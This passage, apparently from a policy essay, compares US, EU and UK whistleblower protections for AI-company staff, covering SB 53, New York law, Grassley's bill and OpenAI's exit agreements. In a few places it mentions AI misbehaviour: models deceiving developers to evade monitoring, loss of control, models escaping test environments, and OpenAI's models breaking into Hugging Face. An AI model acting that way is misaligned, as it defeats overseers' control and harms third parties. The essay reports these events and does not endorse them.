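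The public facts fit either account. Her objections came first, but that would also be true if a colleague had made a genuine complaint about her at about the same time. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, write that she had also raised child-safety concerns and that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. They argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this is a warning to her former colleagues.

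A court would first have to decide whether her objections were protected. Opposing a product as unwise is not reporting a violation of law, and nothing reported about adult mode comes close to meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The 90-day presumption could apply if she had reasonable cause to believe that the product would break a law, such as one protecting children, and had told someone with authority over her. OpenAI would then need to show when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the investigators knew of her objections, and how the company had treated similar complaints, none of which is public.

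In October 2026 OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety employees led to a similar dispute. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation auditing the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

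The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. If her request is on record, an outside reviewer could quickly check that part of her account.

In a similar dispute, a former xAI engineer is suing in California over a dismissal that he says followed repeated warnings about the company's chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce its records, but it is slow and expensive. An AI company that wants its staff to believe its reasons for a dismissal should give them to the dismissed employee in writing and let someone independent compare them with the records.

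## Finding the United States law that protects an AI employee

An employer has to justify dismissing a reporter only if some law protected the report. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the federal laws for private-sector workers mostly deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing. An AI employee therefore has to look for a law that fits their state, their job, the subject of their report and the person they tell. These are the laws most likely to help:

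| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government bodies, or a manager or colleague who can act | Damages, legal fees, early court order, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Certain safety staff of frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers, or breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can act | As above |
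| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of law, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Public bodies or a supervisor | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders and some related fraud | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay |
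| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who report to the SEC | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |

None of these laws clearly protects someone who goes to the press.

### Reporting a broken law in California

Section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. It also forbids employers to adopt any policy that stops staff from reporting lawbreaking (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). But it protects only reports of lawbreaking, which limits its use for AI safety because, until recently, an employee who found a dangerous fault in a model could rarely name a law the company had broken.

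SB 53 gave frontier developers new legal duties. According to LawAI, an employee can now report that a developer failed to tell the state about a serious safety incident in time, published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departed from the safety framework that large developers must publish. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a breach, including a recruiter or an accountant. Creating these duties may be SB 53's most useful contribution, although the protection comes from the older law.

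For example, if the company promised in its published framework to restrict access to a model's weights, the security analyst who found that contractors could copy them can report that the company is breaking its own framework. He doesn't have to show that the lapse could cause a catastrophe or that he is on the safety staff.

Section 1102.5 generally excludes independent contractors. But the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* counts a "client employer", a business that gets workers from a labour contractor, as an employer. So a staffing agency's employee who works at an AI company might be able to sue that company for retaliation. The section also forbids employers to retaliate against an employee because a relative made a protected report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for having no such rule for reports of danger, since spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

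### What SB 53 adds for safety staff

SB 53's own protection extends to dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees". As Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out, these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authority, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
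- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes, among other things, harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

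Nobody yet knows how many employees the law covers, and the courts may have to decide. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

A covered employee may report only to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports there. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

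Under the text that FindLaw publishes, a large frontier developer must send monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response to anyone who reports through its anonymous internal channel. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if they win, the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. The most valuable remedy may be an early court order, because a lawsuit can take years and a dismissed safety researcher quickly loses access to colleagues and systems. A judge can issue a temporary order on "reasonable cause" to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from reporting. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing,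 though it may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. LawAI notes that any employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a breach of SB 53 can also seek an early order.

The official penalty is much weaker. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. LawAI expects any real deterrence to come from the employee's own lawsuit, and an employee who has lost valuable equity could claim far more than the penalty.

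### Which developers SB 53 covers now

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue probably makes xAI a large developer too.

It is less clear whether the law covers Anthropic. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The company could still be covered, because a single model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan wrote only "most". Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, which suggests that it considers itself covered.

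Kaplan's statement is more worrying for the law's future reach. If a leading model takes less computing power to build, a new developer could build one without crossing the threshold, and the developer's safety staff would have no protection under SB 53, however dangerous the model.

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by writing to each of them at least once a year and making sure they acknowledge the notice. A written notice is good evidence that the company considers itself a frontier developer and the recipient a covered employee. A company could remove much of the doubt about who is covered by listing the covered roles in the notice.

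### Whether SB 53 is too narrow

LawAI's main criticism is that employees cannot tell in advance whether a danger is big enough. A researcher may have good reason to think a model could help someone make a poison, but no way of estimating whether the poison would kill 20 people or 200. LawAI knows of no other whistleblower law with such a threshold and fears it will discourage reports.

The other conditions exclude some very large harms. If a model could cause hundreds of deaths through separate events over a year, the law might not cover the danger because of its "single incident" rule. It also might not cover a cyberattack that a person directs, even if the model makes the attack far more destructive.

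The law can protect an employee who warns of a catastrophe without giving anyone clear power to prevent it, so a protected report may achieve little. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and LawAI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

LawAI, though critical, also gives the best argument for limiting the protection to safety staff. The people responsible for handling serious incidents are probably best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. Other employees can still report violations of law. A more general defence is that lawmakers should start modestly with a technology they don't yet understand. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, takes this view of the state AI laws as a whole and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

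The danger of leaking secrets is a weaker reason for SB 53's limits. It justifies restricting who may receive a report, which SB 53 already does, but it does not explain why an employee may tell the attorney general about a risk to 51 people and not about a risk to 50.

Sayidali and colleagues prefer the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which federal law has used for government whistleblowers for decades. They note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. SB 53 uses almost the same words but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. Without that condition, employees would not have to estimate casualties, but they would still have to show that the danger was more than speculative.

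### New York's broader protection

New York has no such threshold. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects an employee who reasonably believes that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. LawAI notes that a significant danger to one person can be enough. The section also covers former employees and people who work for the company as independent contractors.

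The main catch is that employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will not act. In September 2026 the state's attorney general appealed to AI workers for reports. Anyone who responded without first trying to tell a supervisor, and without a good reason to skip that step, may have lost their protection.

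New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Early drafts protected employees, but legislators removed those protections before passing the bill in 2025. Employees of AI companies in New York will still depend on section 740. The Act should help them indirectly, as SB 53 does in California, by creating duties whose breach they can report.

New York and Illinois both protect reports of certain dangers as well as reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only such state, but Illinois's general whistleblower law has covered similar dangers since January 2025. AEI reports that Illinois has now also enacted a frontier AI law.

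Which state's law applies depends mainly on where someone works, so two colleagues can have different rights. If a safety researcher in San Francisco and another in New York wrote a joint memo about a fault, state law might protect only the one in New York.

### Reporting fraud on investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis. Although neither law deals with AI safety, both can help an employee who reports that a company lied to investors about safety, for example by announcing that a model passed a test it had failed.

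Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers public companies, so it helps employees of Google or Meta more than those of a privately held start-up. Dodd-Frank can also apply to a private company that misleads its investors, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only their manager has no claim under it. Both laws depend on financial wrongdoing, and a company that honestly describes a dangerous model to its investors has not committed any.

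### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In the text the U.S. Senate published, section 1 gives the bill's name, section 2 defines who and what it covers, and section 3 contains the protection.

Section 2 of the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing threshold, and an "employer" is almost anyone in business who pays a person for work. The bill would therefore apply to a small start-up, or to a bank that uses AI, as well as to a frontier developer.

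The same section defines two subjects that people may report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The analyst's report about the weights would fit this definition. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger from AI, provided that the danger is substantial and specific and threatens national security or the public's health or safety.

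Section 3(a) forbids employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing someone for a report which that person reasonably believes to be true. The report may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The section also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

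Under Section 3(b), an employee must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department has not decided within 180 days, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. An employee who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

The bill's time limits could mislead employees. An employee has up to six years to sue in court, or three years from learning the relevant facts, but must first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to make that complaint. Unless Congress sets a separate deadline, an employee who waits four months may also lose the chance to sue.

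Section 3(c) prevents employers from using contracts to take these rights away, including contracts that require private arbitration. The bill has no anonymous reporting channel, no reward for people who report, and no fine payable to the government.

### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill's coverage of substantial and specific dangers its defining feature. The bill's wording is narrower, because it defines an AI violation as the failure to respond to such a danger, not the danger itself.

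Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that a model will help plan an attack on a water system. She tells her manager on Tuesday, and the company fires her on Wednesday. The bill, read literally, might not protect her, because she reported the problem before anyone had a chance to respond. She would have a stronger claim if she had waited for the company to ignore it. A court might read the bill more generously and find that the company had already failed to respond appropriately by running the model without safeguards. She would only need to reasonably believe that the company had failed. But she could not know beforehand which reading a court would adopt.

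The phrase has a sensible purpose. Developers routinely find dangerous behaviour in models, and finding it is one purpose of testing. A company that promptly fixes a danger it discovers has done what the public would want, and Congress may not want to encourage staff to report every such discovery to a regulator.

New York law serves the same purpose better by generally requiring employees to tell a supervisor first and protecting them when they do. Congress could copy this by protecting internal reports of any substantial and specific danger, and protecting reports to the government only if the company failed to respond to the danger. As written, the bill may give the least protection to the first internal warning, the report a company most needs.

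### The other federal proposals

Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored a companion bill in the House. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

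Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, have also tried to attach the protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that they submitted the text as amendment SA 6115 on 24 June, and that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". This means senators can still take it up. But senators submitted more than 200 amendments to the bill that day, and most such amendments never get a vote. The amendment would take effect only if Congress included it in the final act.

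Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the defence bill was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the original bill already covered independent contractors.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's bill but limits an "AI violation" to breaches of federal law. It also drops the separate category for security vulnerabilities, so the analyst would need to connect the exposed weights to a breach of law or a danger to the public.

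The draft also protects disclosures "under" the law for federal employees, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law doesn't require a failure to respond to the danger, so the engineer with the water-system warning might be better protected under this draft than under Grassley's bill. But Congress wrote that law for government staff, and an employer could argue that a private worker's report can never fall under it. Stating the danger test directly in the draft would avoid this argument.

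The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Laws of general application would remain enforceable, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should be unaffected. But SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that the ban displaced those rules. Employees might then lose California's protection for reports of danger and get an uncertain federal one.

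Congress has since moved away from overriding state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that would not override stronger state laws: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties. The comparison covers licensing, testing and liability, but not whether the bills protect whistleblowers.

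Even supporters of strict AI laws do not always make whistleblower protection a top priority. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups in a letter to the Senate. Their minimum demands were binding safety standards, independent evaluation and respect for state laws. They listed whistleblower protection among "other important measures" that deserved attention. Yet safety standards and independent evaluation would work better with whistleblower protection, because regulators and evaluators depend on candid staff.

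### One danger and four workers

Suppose someone working on a frontier model has good reason to believe that it could help a terrorist make a chemical weapon and kill about 30 people. The company knows about the danger and plans to release the model anyway, but it has broken no law. The table shows whether the law would protect a report to the right government body, and how the answer in California would change if the likely death toll were 60.

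| Worker | California, 30 deaths | California, 60 deaths | New York, 30 deaths | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, 30 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if passed |
| Another employee | No | No | Yes | Yes, if passed |
| Independent contractor | No | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Yes, if passed |
| Evaluator employed by an outside testing organisation | No | No | Probably not | Only against their own employer, if passed |

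The New York answers apply to a worker who first tells a supervisor or has a good reason not to. The answers for the federal bill are fairly certain only because the company already knows of the danger and has decided to do nothing.

The safety employee in California should recheck her casualty estimate before giving up, because SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If the attack would kill 30 people and seriously injure another 21, the total is 51 and the report qualifies. She needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so she should write down how she reached her estimate before she reports.

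If she cannot reach the 51-person threshold, SB 53 does not protect her even for telling her manager, because the same conditions apply to internal reports. Her best course is to check whether the company has also broken a rule. For example, if it skipped a test that its published framework requires, section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting that. The other employee could also rely on section 1102.5, but the contractor generally could not.

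### The gap for outside evaluators

No law in the table protects the evaluator well, although she may know more about the danger than most of the developer's employees. Whistleblower laws restrain employers, and the developer does not employ her. It can retaliate by ending her access to its models or by giving the next contract to a less critical organisation.

Section 740 probably does not help because it covers only reports about the worker's own employer. Grassley's bill has no such limit, so it would stop the testing organisation from dismissing her for reporting the developer. That would be useful if the developer pressed the organisation to dismiss her. But the developer could still cut off the organisation itself, and she could lose her job anyway. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect evaluators for taking part in a government investigation either.

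The Great American AI Act draft suggests another solution, making reporting part of the evaluator's job. Under the text published by the US House of Representatives, licensed organisations would audit large developers. If a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor who found this would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general within seven days. A developer would find it harder to blame an auditor for a report that the law required. But the duty would not stop the developer from choosing a different auditor next time, and it would not help in the case of 30 deaths, because the draft also sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people.

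Congress could close the gap more directly by forbidding developers to withdraw access or contracts from anyone because they made a protected report. The law would have to let developers end access for genuine reasons, such as a tester's careless handling of dangerous results. Developers could prove those reasons in the same way as an employer who dismisses a whistleblower.

The three newer federal proposals would affect evaluators differently. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations to examine models, which would leave those organisations' staff exposed to retaliation unless the bills protect them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. If those evaluators were federal employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act would already cover their reports of a substantial and specific danger, and the developer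 could not end their contracts.

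## Using European and British whistleblower law

The outside evaluator, whom American law leaves exposed, would have a much stronger claim to protection in the European Union. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors' staff as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Britain's older law excludes more workers but covers reports of dangers even when no rule has been broken.

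### How the AI Act came under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the two laws for people inside AI companies, give the example of an employee who reports that a developer is breaching Article 55 by protecting a powerful general-purpose model poorly against cyberattack. The security analyst who found that contractors could copy a model's weights could make a similar report.

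The Directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers, but many dangers are also breaches under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that knowingly releases a model that could help a terrorist kill 30 people may therefore be breaking the Act, which sets no minimum death toll. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, attempts to conceal breaches, and conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording.

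Koivula and Koch note that it is unclear whether a report qualifies if the risk comes only from a model the company uses internally. This matters because many of the incidents that worry safety staff, such as a model escaping from a test environment, happen before release.

### Uneven national laws

A directive takes effect through the laws that member states pass to implement it. All of them had passed one by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several of these laws fell short in the subjects they covered and in their protection against retaliation. Member states had also not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and the guide warned that some might do so late.

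There are later signs of delay in enforcing the AI Act itself. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These bodies supervise AI products and do not necessarily receive whistleblowers' reports, so the figure is only a rough guide.

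Ireland matters because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. When Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland had not named a regulator to receive reports about AI, although workers could report to a general commissioner for protected disclosures. In *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*, Loughlin (2026) reported in November that the Irish government would review how its whistleblower law works in practice.

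Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so a court might protect a reporter even if the national whistleblower law never mentions AI. But the first employee to rely on that argument would be taking a risk. It would be safer to show that the report also concerns a subject the Directive has always covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or network security. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support group that Koch founded, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is itself a product safety law.

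### Who the Directive protects, and from what

The European Union directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, former staff, job applicants, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The directive also protects individuals who help someone report, and colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation at work over the report. If a couple both worked in AI and one of them reported a breach, the other would therefore be protected too. LawAI found that protection missing from SB 53's rules on reports of danger.

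The Directive also protects an organisation that the reporter owns or works for, and it treats the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. If an evaluator reports a developer and the developer responds by ending its contract with her testing organisation, both she and the organisation could have a claim. The list of forbidden acts does not mention withdrawing access to a model, but it is not exhaustive.

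The Directive makes the employer prove its reasons for a dismissal. An executive dismissed weeks after objecting to a product, as Ryan Beiermeister was at OpenAI, would therefore not need evidence of her managers' motives, but she would still have to show that her objection was a report of a breach. Member states must also penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct a report or bring vexatious lawsuits against a whistleblower.

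Employers often attack the way a reporter obtained the evidence. Under the Directive, reporters are not liable for obtaining information unless doing so was a crime in its own right, and they are not liable for disclosing it if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal the breach. If the analyst copies access logs that he is entitled to read, the company could not sue him for giving them to a regulator, even if his contract forbids him to take documents home. If he hacks into his director's email to find the order to mislead the board, he can still face prosecution. He would also struggle to justify handing over a copy of the weights, because the logs already prove the breach.

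### Internal and external channels

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and an impartial person or department must follow up on each report. The company must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days, and they have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

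Whistleblowers may report directly to an authority. Governments must encourage them to report to the company first, but only where the company can deal with the breach and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation. New York law, by contrast, normally requires an employee to report to a supervisor first.

Someone who reports to an EU body receives the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the EU opened a reporting channel for AI.

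### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. It is for employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and others with a professional connection to a company that provides such models or certain other AI systems. Anyone else can use a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

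Whistleblowers can stay anonymous. They write in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox that does not reveal who they are. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, sets out the deadlines:

- The Office confirms receipt within seven working days.
- It tells the reporter within 14 working days whether it has the power to handle the case.
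- It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

According to AIWI, three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Office on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral source, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

The European Commission's description of the tool includes no usage figures. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on the reports their authorities receive, if those statistics are available centrally, but it doesn't require the AI Office to do the same. Without figures, an employee at an AI developer can't tell whether anyone has used the tool or whether any report had a result.

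Staffing may limit what the Office can do with the reports. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But a small team has the most to gain from insiders who can tell it where to look. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 recounts.

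### What an employee in San Francisco gains

An employee in San Francisco can use the tool too. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that offer their models there, and since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken, so the AI Office may be better able to act on her report. She also gets confidentiality, and the people who read her report understand the technology.

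The Directive does not protect a researcher from retaliation if she lives in California and has an American contract. Koivula and Koch explain that the working relationship must fall under EU law. A researcher who moved to San Francisco on a French employment contract would qualify.

California's laws may not fill the gap. SB 53 does not recognise the AI Office as a recipient of reports. Section 1102.5 concerns breaches of federal, state or local law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not count. AIWI suggests that some American employees could get protection by reporting to the SEC if the company materially misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure.

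She could send the same facts to an American authority that the law does recognise. Even then, the company could argue that it dismissed her for the report to Brussels rather than for the protected one. Her main safeguard is anonymity, which is weak if only a few people knew what she reported.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may help a whistleblower slightly. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. The non-retaliation example covers risks as well as breaches and applies wherever the person works. But it is only an example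 of good culture, and a dismissed employee could not sue on the basis of it. At most, the AI Office might ask the company to explain itself.

### Britain

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees, agency workers and many trainees from their first day and after they leave. The British government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* (April 2026) says the Act is unlikely to protect volunteers, non-executive directors or most self-employed people. A freelancer hired to attack a developer's model and find weaknesses would therefore probably be protected in France but not in Britain. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, wants Britain to adopt the broader European coverage.

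British law protects a wider range of reports. It covers crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, environmental damage, and dangers to anyone's health or safety, including likely future dangers. The danger need not be illegal or threaten a minimum number of people, so a British safety employee could warn their employer about the model that might help to kill 30 people.

Knowing whom to tell outside the company is harder. A worker can tell a lawyer while seeking advice, or a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list. To tell a prescribed person, the worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator. The Information Commissioner handles personal data and the Health and Safety Executive handles dangers from work, but a model that could help someone make a weapon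 fits neither remit well. Government-backed research, summarised by the law firm Hill Dickinson, found gaps in the list and a risk that people who struggle to identify the right body lose protection. Some whistleblowers were also surprised to learn that prescribed persons cannot protect them from retaliation. Whistleblowers who face retaliation have to go to an employment tribunal, which can award unlimited compensation.

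British employers, unlike European ones, have no legal duty to set up a channel or act on a report, but that may change. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing* (2026), on reforming the whole framework and on paying rewards for reports of economic crime. It closes on 8 January 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke says it explores options rather than proposing a settled package, and expects a response in 2027. The only recent change to what workers can report came in April 2026, when the law began to list sexual harassment explicitly.

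For AI workers, the simplest improvement would be to name a prescribed person for AI. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has the expertise for the role, but it relies on developers' cooperation for access and might be reluctant to receive complaints about them.

### Going public

The Directive protects people who go public in two main situations. The first is when they have already reported to an authority, either directly or after first reporting to their company, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline. The second is when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that going to the authority would bring retaliation or probably achieve nothing. Koivula and Koch add that member states have implemented these rules differently and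 often treat going public as a last resort.

British law protects someone who goes to the press only if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, are not acting for personal gain, and are acting reasonably in the circumstances. They must also meet one of several further conditions, two of which appear in the table.

| What the worker did before going to the press | EU directive | Britain |
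|---|---|---|
| Told only the employer, which did nothing | Not protected, unless there is an urgent danger or good reason to distrust the authority | Protected if going public was reasonable |
| Told the authority, which did nothing by its deadline | Protected | Protected if going public was reasonable |
| Told nobody, because irreversible harm was imminent | Protected | Protected if the failure was "exceptionally serious" and going public was reasonable |

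An American employee of a private company has no clear protection in any of these cases. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper. Whistleblowers who go to the press can also lose a reward. *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026) describes a September ruling in which a court denied an SEC award to a man who had first taken evidence of foreign bribery to a journalist, even though his disclosure started the investigation. The ruling concerned rewards, not retaliation. Jones, who criticizes it, has her own whistleblower case against the state of Florida.

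Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that legal protection should depend on the warning itself rather than the channel used to give it. This argument is stronger for AI than for finance, because an American authority may have no power over a danger that breaks no law, which leaves public pressure as the only remedy. Public pressure can work. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024, after media coverage, OpenAI backed down in a dispute over the equity of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. But that dispute was about a contract, and it is harder to show that publicity would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

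The main argument against protecting whistleblowers who go public is that publicity can't be undone. A newspaper report may ruin an innocent colleague or reveal to thieves that a company's weights are poorly guarded, whereas a regulator can check a claim before acting on it and keep the details secret. Fear of leaks might also lead managers to show test results to fewer people, so fewer employees could notice a problem.

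The European conditions address much of this because they require most reports to go to an authority first and protect only disclosures that the reporter reasonably thinks are necessary to reveal the breach. The analyst could tell a newspaper that contractors can copy the weights, but would have trouble justifying an explanation of how to do it. Congress could adopt the same conditions, but it would need to adapt the first one for dangers that no agency has the power to address. In those cases, waiting three months for an answer from an agency that cannot act may only give the company time to release the model.

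## Writing contracts that do not silence reporters or license leaks

Most employees at AI companies sign a confidentiality agreement long before they have anything to report. A company needs these agreements to protect its models, but it can also use them to stop people from warning outsiders. OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-documented example of this at an AI developer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

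OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, which vests (becomes theirs to keep) over several years. From 2019, the company threatened in its exit documents to cancel the vested equity of anyone who left without signing a release. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who saw the agreement, wrote that it banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that it existed (quoted on Simon Willison's blog).

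Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, and he refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues value the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which the blog post *OpenAI Exodus* says was 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement still bound him.

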